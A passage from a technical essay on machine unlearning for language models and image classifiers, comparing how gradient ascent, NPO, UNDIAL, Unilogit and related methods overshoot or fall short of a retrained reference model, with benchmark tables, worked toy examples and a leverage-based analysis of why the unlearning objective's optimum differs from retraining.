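Gradient ascent appeared to work when the forget set was just ten random images. Some runs came close to the retrained models on the forget set without damaging the classifier. But these runs needed the right learning rate and stopping point, and the researchers could identify them only because they had the retrained models. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call the result an illusion, and warn that trying enough settings on a small forget set can turn up one that seems to succeed. They attribute the wider failures mainly to correlations between the forget and retain sets.

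### A score with a direction

MUSE's privacy leakage score can detect overshoot. It uses an attack called Min-K% Prob, which looks at the least likely tokens in a text, and compares the attack's AUC on the unlearned and retrained models:

leakage = 100 × (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model.

In MUSE, the AUC is near 0 if the forget set looks much more familiar to the model than unseen text, and near 1 if it looks much less familiar. A negative leakage score therefore indicates too little forgetting, and a positive score indicates too much. On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47, so the score could range from −100 to about +113.

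Lee, Huang and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama-2-7B in 2024. The table gives their results on news data for gradient ascent and NPO, each alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, or with a KL penalty that keeps the model's outputs on the retain set close to the original model's. The memory and knowledge scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Verbatim memory, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set | Privacy leakage |
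|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | −96.1 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| NPO + retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8 |

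Adding retain training to gradient ascent produced a leakage of 108.1, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. An attacker could identify the forgotten articles almost perfectly because the model assigned them abnormally low probability. With the KL penalty, an attacker could identify them almost as easily because the model still assigned them high probability.

NPO with retain training overshot on verbatim memory of the forgotten articles, which fell far below the retrained model's, but undershot on knowledge of their contents, which stayed far above it.

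The leakage score, like other membership tests, is unreliable when a model has collapsed. Plain gradient ascent scored 5.2, just outside the benchmark's accepted range of −5 to 5, yet the model could no longer answer any questions about the retained articles. On the Harry Potter books, gradient ascent also reduced the memory and knowledge scores to zero, but its leakage was −25.0, which would suggest too little forgetting.

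Newer results on the news articles show the same overshoot for the older methods. In *GROM* (2026), NPO and gradient difference both had leakage above +100, while GROM had −3.80. GROM computes a single edit to the model's weights by formula instead of repeated gradient steps, so it can't drift in the same way, though someone still has to choose the strength of the edit. The exact leakage figures may be imprecise, since *EvoMU* (2026) notes that Min-K% Prob can vary a lot with the sample of texts.

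### What the remedies need to know

Stopping early could prevent overshoot, but the developer needs a signal for when to stop. Lee, Huang and colleagues stopped each gradient-based method at the first epoch in which the model's knowledge of the retain set fell below the retrained model's, or after ten epochs if that never happened. Even though this rule uses the retrained model, it did not prevent collapse. On the news articles, the original model's score was only 0.2 points above the threshold, so almost any decline should have triggered a stop. Gradient ascent still ended at zero, presumably because the model collapsed within a single epoch. The rule also does not test whether the model has forgotten the right amount.

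Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, propose a way to choose the stopping point without a retrained model. They designed SCRUB to produce a high error on the forget set, which suits tasks such as removing harmful biases. For privacy, they want an error only as high as a retrained model's, so they add a "rewinding" step:

1. Collect validation examples that the model has not trained on and that resemble the forget set. If the forget set is all from one class, so are the validation examples.
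2. Run SCRUB and save a checkpoint after every epoch.
3. Measure the final model's error on the validation examples.
4. Return to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

Rewinding is based on the idea that a model that has forgotten the forget set should do about as well on it as on similar unseen data. Kurmanji and colleagues found that rewinding greatly improved protection against membership attacks. It works best when the forget set is large and ordinary, because the developer can then find similar examples. It would be hard to apply to one person's unusual records. If SCRUB has damaged the final model, the validation error will also be too high a target. Rewinding matches only an average, so it can't give the three photographs their separate targets.

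*FaLW* (2026) tries to correct how much the model forgets each example during unlearning. It compares the model's confidence on each forget-set example with its range of confidence on unseen data, then changes that example's weight in the loss if the model appears to have forgotten it too little or too much. This is closer to what the problem requires, but it still estimates a range of plausible targets rather than the correct target for each example.

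Another approach is to make the push fade sooner. In weighted gradient ascent (WGA), Wang and colleagues multiply gradient ascent's loss on each token by p^α, where p is the token's probability, so that tokens that are already unlikely get little further push. They describe this weighting as a form of early stopping. They also apply NPO's weight to each token separately, which they call TNPO. Both methods need a setting for how quickly the push fades, and the right setting depends on the unknown targets.

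On TOFU's 5 per cent forget set with Llama-2-7B, TNPO reduced extraction strength on the forgotten answers from 0.77 to 0.02 and preserved the model's general usefulness. But its forget quality was about 10⁻¹⁴, the same as before unlearning, and WGA reached only 8 × 10⁻⁸. With the smaller model Phi-1.5, the same methods reached 0.11 and 0.27, both above 0.05. Weakening the update as unlearning proceeds can therefore prevent collapse without making the model match the retrained reference, although it sometimes comes close.

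*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a single ascent step can unlearn data from a small network, in the sense that the weights go from nearly satisfying a set of optimality conditions for all the data to nearly satisfying them for the retain set. Ascent can therefore move the weights in the right direction, but the proof requires a carefully chosen step size, and most practical methods take many steps.

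The most direct remedy is to estimate the missing targets. Georgiev and colleagues estimate how much each training example influences the classifier's output for a given image. They then subtract the influence of the forget-set examples from the original model's output to predict what a retrained classifier would output. If the original model gives the cat photograph log-odds of 2.9, and the forget set contains that photograph, with an influence of 1.8, and a similar one, with an influence of 0.7, the predicted log-odds are 0.4, a probability of about 60 per cent. They then finetune the classifier to minimize the squared difference between its outputs and these predictions on the forget set and a sample of the retain set.

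Unlike ascent, a loss with a target output pushes the output back if it goes past the target. In experiments that used a retrained model's true outputs as targets, images that reached their targets generally stayed there, and overshoot was rare. Outputs predicted from influence estimates worked nearly as well, but making those estimates required training between 1,000 and 40,000 classifiers on random parts of the data. A developer can reuse the estimates for many deletion requests, but for a large language model, making them this way would take far more computation than retraining the model once. A faster approximation used a thousandth of the computation and was still effective, though the unlearned classifiers matched the retrained ones less closely.

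## Where the removed probability goes

A model's probabilities for all possible answers sum to 1, so making one answer less likely makes others more likely. Gradient ascent and NPO have no loss term that controls which answers gain probability. A retrained model spreads its probability over plausible guesses, such as the videographer and the dermatologist in Cho and colleagues' question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. An unlearned model can give the true answer the same probability as the retrained model does and still be far from it, because the rest of the probability has gone to different outputs.

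### Ten steps of gradient ascent

Suppose a question has four possible one-token answers, and training can change each answer's score without affecting anything else. The original model gives the true answer a probability of 0.80 and guesses A, B and C probabilities of 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. One step of gradient ascent with a step size of 1 lowers the true answer's score by 1 − 0.80, or 0.20, and raises each guess's score by that guess's own probability. The new probabilities are about 0.74, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01. Guess A, the runner-up, receives 85 per cent of the probability that the true answer lost.

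The table continues the process and compares it with an invented retrained model.

| Steps | True answer | Guess A | Guess B | Guess C | Two-way KL from retrained model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2.79 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 | 4.76 |
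| Retrained model | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

After five steps the true answer is close to its target, but guess A has twice the probability that the retrained model gives it. The model is closest to the retrained one after four steps, when it is still 1.14 nats away, and from the eighth step it is further away than before unlearning. In the cat example, gradient ascent passed exactly through the retrained model's distribution because there were only two outcomes, so all the probability removed from one went to the other. With four outcomes, a gap remains even if unlearning stops at the best step.

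Guesses B and C gain probability at first and then lose nearly all of it. To see why, let p be the true answer's probability and S the sum of the squares of the guesses' probabilities. For small steps, a guess gains only if its own probability is above S − p(1 − p). This threshold is negative at the start, so every guess gains. After four steps it is about 0.15, and guess B, at 0.07, begins to lose. The most likely guess always gains, because S cannot exceed that guess's probability.

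### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration the squeezing effect. They wanted to explain why long runs of DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. Almost every response they tracked became less likely, including rephrasings of the preferred and rejected responses, so the probability had to go somewhere else.

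In logistic regression, pushing one output down provably makes the most likely of the other outputs more likely. More generally, likely outputs tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect is stronger if the distribution already has a sharp peak, as a pretrained language model's usually does, or if the output being pushed down is already unlikely.

They tested the idea on language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. At each position in the preferred response, they recorded the log-probability of whichever token the model ranked first. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. Ordinary finetuning had raised the log-probability of its training response by less, from −130 to −90.

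These experiments used chat data, where the rejected response is often unlikely from the start. Unlearning instead starts from a memorised answer with a high probability, so the squeezing should be mild at first and become severe once the answer is unlikely. If so, overshoot makes the true answer too unlikely and also takes probability away from most of the plausible alternatives.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is consistent with this interpretation. Before DPO, they finetuned the model on both the preferred and rejected responses, which made the rejected responses more likely. The squeezing during DPO was then weaker. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's responses won 69 per cent of comparisons with the baseline's when ChatGPT was the judge, and 60 per cent when Claude was.

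### What shared weights change

In a real network, one set of weights produces the scores for every question, so no score moves alone. For a small step of size η on a forget-set example f, Ren and Sutherland write the change in the model's log-probabilities on another input x as approximately

−η · A(x) · K(x, f) · G(f).

G is the push that the loss applies to the scores on f. K measures how much a weight change that affects f also affects x. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities and depends only on the model's current probabilities for x. The four-answer example assumes that K passes the push on f's scores through unchanged and passes none of it to other questions.

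Because responses share the same weights, lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of similar ones. In the DPO experiments, rephrasings of the rejected response fell in probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred response, although the training data contained neither. A paraphrase of a forgotten answer tends to gain probability if it is the runner-up, but it also tends to lose probability because it resembles the answer that training is suppressing.

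The gain seems to be the larger effect early in unlearning. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tracked log-probabilities during training and found that both gradient ascent and NPO first made other high-probability responses more likely, most of them close in meaning to the forgotten text. The gradient ascent model later collapsed. The NPO model stopped repeating the exact words but kept much of its probability on paraphrases, and its outputs stayed considerably closer in meaning to the forgotten text than the retrained model's did.

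*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) makes a similar argument, that a synonym takes over when training suppresses a word. Its derivation assumes that the differences between the other scores stay fixed, so the removed probability spreads in proportion to what each alternative already had. Under that assumption, guess A in the four-answer example would end with 75 per cent. It actually ends with 99.9 per cent, because gradient ascent raises a likely guess's score more than an unlikely one's. The paper is right about which alternative gains most but underestimates the gain, at least when the scores can move independently.

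The removed probability can concentrate on one token or scatter over many. *ReLearn* (2025) reports both outcomes in Llama 2. After NPO, the token originally ranked second became the top token. Gradient ascent also suppressed other likely tokens, which left the probability scattered over random ones. In Gemma, which started with a single high peak, unlearning spread the probability more evenly over random tokens. The four-answer example cannot produce this scattering because nothing in it pushes the runner-up down. In a language model, the shared weights presumably do, because suppressing many answers at once also suppresses the words and patterns they have in common.

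### Repetition, refusals and plain pictures

The training objective favours some of the outputs that replace a forgotten answer, while others are side effects. The table classifies the main departures from the retrained model in Cho and colleagues' experiments this way.

| Output after unlearning | Method | Part of the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tokens | Gradient ascent, gradient difference | No |
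| Repeated tokens | IHL | Partly: its loss raises the most likely alternative |
| Unrelated text | NPO | No |
| Refusals | DPO | Yes: the refusal is the preferred response |
| Pictures in no particular style | ESD, EDiff | Yes: the methods train the generator to ignore the style |

Smaller updates might reduce a side effect such as repetition, but minimising DPO's loss more thoroughly would only make the model refuse more consistently. Whether refusal is a fault depends on the aim of unlearning.

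Of the departures from the retrained reference, the squeezing effect best explains repetition. If the same token becomes the most likely one in many contexts, the model keeps producing it, and each repetition can make the next more likely. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UNDIAL*, measured this on GPT-Neo, a small open language model, using passages that it had memorised. Their strongest setting of gradient ascent eliminated the measured memorisation, but a score for repeated phrases rose from 0.035 to 0.990. Perplexity fell from 17.2 to 3.4 because repetitive text is easy to predict, although lower perplexity normally suggests more fluent text.

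The explanation for NPO's unrelated passages is less certain. NPO pushes down the suppressed answer less strongly, which may keep the model fluent while moving probability to text that happens to share words or patterns with that answer. The squeezing effect cannot explain the plain pictures, because diffusion models do not use a softmax to select an image.

### Building a target without retraining

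Some newer methods specify a whole output distribution as the target and train the model to match it. If the target stays fixed, the loss has a stopping point and determines what should replace the answer. A good target is hard to choose without the retrained model.

UNDIAL (unlearning via self-distillation on adjusted logits) starts from the original model's scores, or logits. For each token in a forget-set text, Dong and colleagues subtract a constant γ from that token's logit and leave the others unchanged. The softmax turns the adjusted logits into a target distribution, which stays fixed while the model trains to match it.

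In the four-answer example, γ = 3.6 gives a target of about 0.10, 0.68, 0.18 and 0.04. The true answer has the right probability, and the guesses keep their original proportions. This target is 0.44 nats from the retrained model, much closer than gradient ascent ever came. The gap remains because the original model favoured guess A more than the retrained one does, and no choice of γ can correct that. With γ = 10, the true answer falls to 0.0002 and the distance is 1.10 nats. As with NPO's β, no single γ suits every token.

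The problem is worst for ordinary words. If a forgotten sentence contains "the" where any English speaker would expect it, a retrained model would predict it too, so lowering its probability moves the unlearned model away from the retrained one. Dong and colleagues tried a version of UNDIAL that trains only on nouns and names. It gave a better trade-off between removing memorised text and preserving the quality of the model's writing.

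In *Unilogit*, Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025) remove the need to choose γ. They set the forgotten token's target probability to 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, and rescale the other tokens' probabilities. They also recompute the target from the current model at every step, reasoning that the targets will improve as the model moves towards the retrained one.

Recomputing the target has a drawback that is easy to miss. Let p be the forgotten token's current probability. Substituting the target into Unilogit's forget loss, the KL divergence from the model to the target, gives

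loss = p · log(pV) + (1 − p) · log[(1 − p)/(1 − 1/V)].

Unilogit's loss depends only on p, the forgotten token's probability, and is zero once p equals 1/V, however the model divides the rest. For a single token, its gradient points in the same direction as gradient ascent's, but it shrinks as p falls and reverses if p goes below 1/V. In the four-answer example with a realistic vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the model would end with about 99.9 per cent on guess A. The loss therefore stops pushing the forgotten token down at 1/V but does not stop the squeezing.

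This may be why gradient ascent's results closely followed Unilogit's on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, until gradient ascent damaged the model. In one RWKU example, Unilogit also seems to have replaced the correct answer with a runner-up. Asked which novella collection marked Stephen King's first major shift away from horror, the original model should answer *Different Seasons*. After Unilogit, the model answered *Four Past Midnight*, another of King's collections.

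Other methods get their targets from different places. For image classifiers, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, use images that the model never trained on:

1. Take a batch of forget-set images and count how many belong to each class.
2. Draw held-out images with the same class counts.
3. Average the original model's predictions on the held-out images.
4. Train the model to give that average prediction for every forget-set image in the batch, alongside ordinary training on the retain set.

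This is a sensible way to estimate how the model treats unseen images in general. The original model has learned from the forget set, but Mirlach and colleagues expected averaging over unseen images to dilute that influence, and a comparison with predictions from a real retrained model supported this for randomly chosen forget sets. But the method gives every image in a batch the same target. Suppose half the images are cats and half are lorries, and the model gives unseen images of each a 90 per cent probability of the right label and 10 per cent of the other. The target for every image is then 50 per cent cat and 50 per cent lorry, whereas a retrained model would probably give a typical cat photograph about 90 per cent cat. Smaller, single-class batches would avoid this error but would still ignore differences between one cat and another.

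*Temper-Then-Tilt* keeps the original model's weights unchanged and corrects its probabilities when it generates text. It treats the training data as a mixture of retained and forgotten material. By Bayes' rule, we can get the distribution of the retained data by multiplying the original probability of each output by the probability that the output comes from the retain set, then rescaling. A small classifier, trained on the original model's hidden states, estimates the probability that an output comes from the retain set.

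A small classifier error can be serious when the original model is very confident. Suppose the model gives a memorised token a probability of 99.99 per cent and one alternative 0.01 per cent, and the classifier gives the memorised token a 1 per cent chance of being retained and the alternative 99 per cent. Multiplying the model's probabilities by the classifier's and rescaling still leaves the memorised token with 99 per cent. The method therefore first flattens the original distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/T. With T = 2, the memorised token ends with 50 per cent, and with T = 4 it ends with 9 per cent.

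Flattening also weakens predictions about which a retrained model would be confident. *Temper-Then-Tilt* proves a bound on the added error, which gets worse as the retained distribution becomes more concentrated. The formula is also undefined for questions that occur only in the forget set. The retained data contains no answers to such a question, so the true probability of being retained is zero for every answer, and rescaling would mean dividing zero by zero. A retrained model answers by generalising from other questions, while the corrected model's answer depends on how the classifier generalises, which the formula does not determine. The method had better forget quality than its baselines on TOFU, but we cannot tell from that score whether its guesses match a retrained model's answers.

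*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* makes a copy of the model and flattens its attention, which controls how much each token draws on the others in the text. The original model then trains to match the copy's outputs. As in UNDIAL, this target is definite but comes from a model that has seen the forget set.

### Measured distances from a retrained model

Measurements of KL divergence from a retrained model are available for both UNDIAL and Unilogit, using Llama-2-7B and MUSE's news articles. These measurements test whether unlearning inevitably moves a model away from the retrained one.

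Dong and colleagues measured the distance throughout training. On the forget set, NPO's distance stayed roughly constant at first, then the model briefly began to unlearn before collapsing. Gradient ascent diverged faster. UNDIAL reached a substantially lower distance in far fewer steps and stayed there. Values of γ from 2 to 8 gave similar distances on the forget set, while larger values increased the distance on the retain set. A method can therefore settle at a stable distance, but it still needs a γ that suits both sets.

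Vasilev and colleagues measured distances from the retrained model on 100 forget-set samples, using the original model's distance as the baseline. Unilogit's target distributions moved closer to the retrained model during training, and their distance ended well below the baseline. UNDIAL's targets were no closer to the retrained model than the original model was, and their distance approached the baseline as γ fell towards zero. Unilogit's final outputs were significantly closer to the retrained model's than those of NPO or UNDIAL.

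This is good evidence that unlearning can move a model toward the retrained model. But the ranking of final outputs alone does not show whether NPO and UNDIAL ended further from the retrained model than the original was. The result below the baseline is also for Unilogit's targets, not its outputs.

Unilogit's target always gives the forgotten token the same probability, 1/V, so a target can get closer to the retrained model only if the relative probabilities of the other tokens improve. The forget loss does not control those probabilities, so the improvement must come from something else, probably the shared weights or the second part of Unilogit's training, which keeps the model's outputs on the retain set close to the original model's.

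A target built only from the original model can be closer to the retrained model than the original is, although Vasilev and colleagues conclude otherwise. In the four-answer example, UNDIAL's target reduced the distance from 2.79 to 0.44 nats. When distance is measured by KL(r‖p), where r is the retrained model, a small enough γ always reduces it if the original model gives the forgotten tokens more probability, on average, than the retrained one does. Their finding is better read as applying only to the values of γ they tried, and they acknowledge that careful tuning might do better.

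Unilogit still fell short on the same benchmark's ordinary scores. The table gives selected settings, most with the KL penalty on the retain set.

| Model | Verbatim memory, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6 | 63.3 | 55.0 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.3 | 33.9 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 57.4 |
| NPO + KL | 40.7 | 59.4 | 50.6 | −93.8 |
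| UNDIAL + KL, low learning rate | 42.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | −99.8 |
| UNDIAL + KL, high learning rate | 22.6 | 25.9 | 30.8 | −98.1 |
| Unilogit + KL | 33.6 | 52.5 | 48.2 | −99.7 |

This Unilogit setting removed about 63 per cent of the excess verbatim memory and 37 per cent of the excess knowledge. Its privacy leakage hardly changed, so an attacker could still identify the forgotten articles almost perfectly. NPO without the penalty overshot the retrained model on every score, while Unilogit did not reach it.

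Unilogit can also lower the probability of forgotten text too far, because its uniform target represents complete uncertainty about each forgotten token, and a retrained model is rarely that uncertain. Vasilev and colleagues used it to remove one seller's 387 listings from a model trained on e-commerce data. Their strongest setting raised the loss on those listings from 0.10 to 10.78. Guessing uniformly among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.8. They had no retrained model for comparison, but one would surely predict the ordinary words in a product listing better than that. A milder setting reached a loss of 6.64 and did little damage to similar listings, but it still gave the forgotten text an average probability of about 0.1 per cent per token.

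## Why the unlearning objective has a different optimum from retraining

Gradient difference and similar methods include training on the retain set, which the retrained model by definition fits best. But their combined loss has its minimum at a different model, so even a developer who minimised it perfectly would not get the retrained one.

Suppose a courier company predicts the same delivery time for every parcel, using training data on three parcels that took 9, 11 and 16 days. The prediction with the smallest total squared error is the average, 12 days. The customer whose parcel took 16 days then asks the company to delete the record. Retraining on the other two parcels gives a prediction of 10 days. If the company instead minimises the squared error on the two retained parcels minus 0.8 times the squared error on the deleted one, the optimum is 6 days. The original prediction was 2 days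 above the retrained one, and the unlearned prediction is 4 days below it.

### One objective, three models

Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, analyse the general form of this objective:

retain loss − ρ · forget loss.

Here each loss is a sum over examples, so every example counts equally, and ρ sets the strength of the ascent. The retain loss may also include a ridge penalty, which pulls the model's weights towards zero. At ρ = −1 the two minus signs cancel, leaving the ordinary loss on all the data, so the minimum is the original model. At ρ = 0 only the retain loss remains, so the minimum is the retrained model. Unlearning should therefore move the model from the minimum at ρ = −1 to the minimum at ρ = 0, but gradient difference uses a positive ρ, whose minimum lies beyond the retrained model.

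The table gives the courier company's best prediction for several values of ρ.

| ρ | Prediction (days) | Distance from retrained model | Squared error on the deleted parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (original model) | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| 0 (retrained model) | 10 | 0 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 144 |
| 1.5 | −8 | 18 | 576 |
| 2 | No minimum | – | – |

The error on the deleted parcel rises with each row of the table. An evaluator who treated a higher forget loss as better would choose ρ = 1.5, where the company predicts that parcels arrive eight days before it sends them. At ρ = 2 the prediction falls without limit, because the reward for getting the deleted parcel wrong grows as fast as the penalty for getting the other two wrong.

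The reason applies to neural networks as well as to averages. The retrained model minimizes the retain loss, so a tiny change to its weights has almost no effect on that loss. The forget loss usually has a slope there, because the retrained model makes errors on the forget set. For any positive ρ, a small move in the direction that increases those errors therefore improves the unlearning objective. The two optima coincide only if the forget loss is also flat at the retrained model, for example because that model predicts the forget set perfectly.

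### Leverage

How far the optimum moves depends on leverage, which measures how freely a model could change its prediction for an example without fitting the retain set worse. An example that closely resembles thousands of retained examples has low leverage, because changing its prediction would make the predictions for those examples worse, while an unusual example has high leverage.

For linear regression with one forget example, let x be that example's input, X the table of retained inputs, n the total number of training examples and λ the strength of the ridge penalty. The leverage, scaled by the number of examples, is

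k = xᵀ(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹x.

In the courier example every input is 1 and there is no ridge penalty, so k is one divided by the number of retained parcels, or 0.5. Let e be the retrained model's error on the forget example, which is 6 days. Zhao and colleagues' formulas then give these distances from the retrained model's prediction:

- original model: k/(1 + k) · e
- unlearned model: ρk/(1 − ρk) · e

The original and unlearned models' predictions lie on opposite sides of the retrained model's, with the original model's closer to the recorded answer and the unlearned model's farther from it. With k = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, their distances from the retrained model's prediction are 0.33 and 0.67 times the retrained model's error, or 2 and 4 days in the example.

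Setting the two distances equal gives a threshold that does not appear in the paper but follows directly from its formulas. The unlearned model is further from the retrained one than the original was whenever

ρ > 1/(1 + 2k).

The unlearned model's error, e/(1 − ρk), keeps growing as ρ approaches 1/k, the threshold at which the objective no longer has a minimum, so the forget loss can't be used to detect this threshold.

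A developer has the least room for ascent on the examples that most need unlearning. The threshold is 0.98 for a very ordinary example with k = 0.01, but only 0.05 for an unusual one with k = 10. Deletion matters most for unusual examples, because the original model's distance from the retrained one is 91 per cent of e when k is 10 and 1 per cent when k is 0.01.

With one forget example, the threshold is the same for every other input, because removing that example shifts all of a linear model's predictions in fixed proportions, and overshooting shifts them in the same proportions with the sign reversed. With several forget examples, the proportions can differ. On the forget set itself, however, if ρ is at least 1 and a minimum exists, the unlearned model ends up further from the retrained model than the original model was, unless the retrained model has no error that the ascent could amplify.

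Common implementations use a ρ far above 1. The gradient-difference loss given earlier, −L(F) + L(R), subtracts one average from another, so each forget example has more weight when the forget set is small. In terms of sums, ρ is the number of retained examples divided by the number of forgotten ones. This is 9 for TOFU's 10 per cent forget set and 99 for the 1 per cent set. In the courier company example, ρ would be 2, and the loss would have no minimum. Language models are not linear regressions, so the threshold does not carry over exactly. But it suggests that a short run or a low learning rate protects a model trained this way, and that more thorough optimization would make the model worse.

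### What other methods change

NPO's weight on each forget example reduces the distance but doesn't eliminate it. If we hold that weight fixed at its value w at the retrained model, the formula becomes ρwk/(1 − ρwk) · e. With w = 0.5 in the courier example, the unlearned model ends up 0.25e from the retrained one, closer than the original model, which is 0.33e away. The distance would be zero only if w were zero at the retrained model.

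Plain gradient ascent has no retain loss. With a ridge penalty, its optimum, if one exists, depends only on the forget set, so it is unrelated to what a model would learn from the retain set.

A Newton step does estimate the retrained model. It uses the curvature of the retain loss to calculate how far deleting the data should move the weights. In the courier example, the original model's error on the deleted parcel is 4 days and the leverage is 0.5, so the step moves the prediction by 2 days, from 12 to 10. The step is exact for linear regression with squared error but approximate for neural networks, and calculating the curvature for a large model usually takes too much compute.

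A single ascent step can also work. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* assumes that the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, as random inputs with very many features tend to be. Linear regression shows why this helps. Deleting an example shifts the weights in the direction (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹x, while an ascent step shifts them along x. If x is orthogonal to every retained input, the two directions are the same, and a step of the right length ends exactly at the retrained model. Otherwise, the directions generally differ and no step length is exactly right. The paper's theorem does not conflict with Zhao and colleagues' analysis, which concerns the minimum of the unlearning loss rather than the first step.

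### Similar forget losses on MNIST

Zhao and colleagues tested their theory on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using 4,000 training images and a network with one hidden layer of 24 units. In each experiment, they removed either all the images of one digit or 200 random images. They compared gradient difference, NPO and a Newton step with SimNPO and ProjGD. SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not use the original model as a reference. ProjGD is gradient difference with an extra step that removes the part of each update that would most affect a sample of retained images.

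They measured each model's distance from a reference model as the root-mean-square difference between their output scores before the softmax.

| Method | Forget loss, one digit removed | Distance, one digit removed | Distance, random images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 4.37 to 4.40 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| NPO | 4.37 to 4.40 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Gradient difference | 4.37 to 4.40 | 0.038 | 0.010 |
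| ProjGD | 4.37 to 4.40 | 0.509 | 0.449 |
| Newton step | 2.97 | 0.728 | 0.455 |

When one digit was removed, the first four methods had almost the same forget loss and a forget accuracy of zero. Yet ProjGD was about 58 times as far from the reference as SimNPO. This is clear evidence that forget loss does not determine a model's outputs, but much weaker evidence about which method unlearns best.

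All the unlearning runs started from the original model, as they would in practice, but the problem is that the reference did too. Zhao and colleagues made it by training the original model for another 500 steps on the retain set. The four iterative methods also took 500 steps, with the same optimizer and learning rate. SimNPO's weights on the forgotten digit had fallen to about 0.0001, which effectively turned off its forget term, so it repeated almost exactly the training that had produced the reference. Gradient difference and NPO kept their forget terms, but with ρ at about 0.0007 on average. The small distances between these methods and the reference therefore mostly show that two nearly identical runs of training the original model on the retain set give nearly the same result.

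SimNPO's advantage also came from its default β, which is 2.5 compared with NPO's 0.1, rather than from the method itself. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two values in a separate test, NPO's forget term switched off instead of SimNPO's.

The experiment also does not test the threshold. The study does not report the original model's output distance in these runs, so we cannot tell whether any method ended further from the retrained model than it started. The researchers set ρ to 30 per cent of the estimated value at which the minimum would disappear. For a single example in linear regression, ρk = 0.3 puts the unlearned model 0.43e from the retrained model, which is closer than the original whenever k is above 0.75.

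A comparison that matched the forget loss more deliberately found smaller differences. For 200 random images, the researchers adjusted ρ in six methods until each method's forget loss was within about 10 per cent of the reference model's. The average KL divergence from the reference on the forget set then ranged from 0.053 nats for SimNPO to 0.106 for IMU, a form of gradient ascent that gives more weight to influential examples. Forget accuracy ranged from 90.4 to 97.2 per cent, against 94.0 for the reference. A membership inference attack performed close to chance on every model, so it would not have distinguished the methods either.

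The leverage formula does predict one pattern in the results, because it makes the distance proportional to the retrained model's error on the forget set. A model retrained without any images of a digit makes much larger errors on that digit than on 200 random images. The measured errors were 4.6 times as large for the digit, and the distance for gradient difference was 3.8 times as large, while the leverage estimates were only 1.3 to 1.6 times as large.

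### Where the formula stops working

The formula is exact for linear regression. For neural networks, Zhao and colleagues replace the network with a linear approximation around the retrained reference model, which is accurate only near that model. In experiments on MNIST and a small classifier built on CIFAR-10 image features, they started gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO at the reference and followed the minimum as it moved. On the forget set, the predicted and actual changes in outputs correlated at 0.89 to 0.98. Predictions of the size of the changes were less accurate, with relative errors between 0.25 and 0.84. All the endpoints were within 0.005 of the reference in weight distance.

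A developer starts from the original model instead. In one MNIST run, Zhao and colleagues minimised the same gradient-difference loss from both starting points. Training from the reference returned to the minimum that the formula describes, but training from the original model reached another point where the gradient was zero. That point was 1.8 away in weight distance for forgetting random images and 2.5 away for forgetting a whole digit. The outputs there differed from the reference's by 0.26 and 0.39 respectively, and the predicted changes were almost uncorrelated with the actual ones.

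This result comes from only one seed, but it affects how we should read the theory. A neural network's loss can have many minima, and the one that unlearning reaches may differ from the retrained model for reasons unrelated to ρ. The argument about slopes still holds, so the retrained model is generally not a minimum of the unlearning loss. But the formula does not predict how far a practical run will end up from the retrained model, and on TOFU the researchers use leverage only to rank examples by how much unlearning will disturb them.

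### Random forget sets

The forget set and the retain set often resemble each other, and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that ascent methods fail because they ignore this. They start with forget sets chosen at random. A retrained model has never seen such a set, and its examples come from the same source as the test data, so the model should be about equally accurate on both. If the forget set has m examples, the probability that the two accuracies differ by ε or more is at most

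2 · e^(−2mε²).

With 500 random images, the probability of a ten-percentage-point difference is below 1 in 10,000. With ten images, the bound on that probability is greater than 1, so it is uninformative.

For a large random forget set, the right target for forget accuracy is the test accuracy, which is usually high. A method that drives forget accuracy to zero therefore ends up far below the target.

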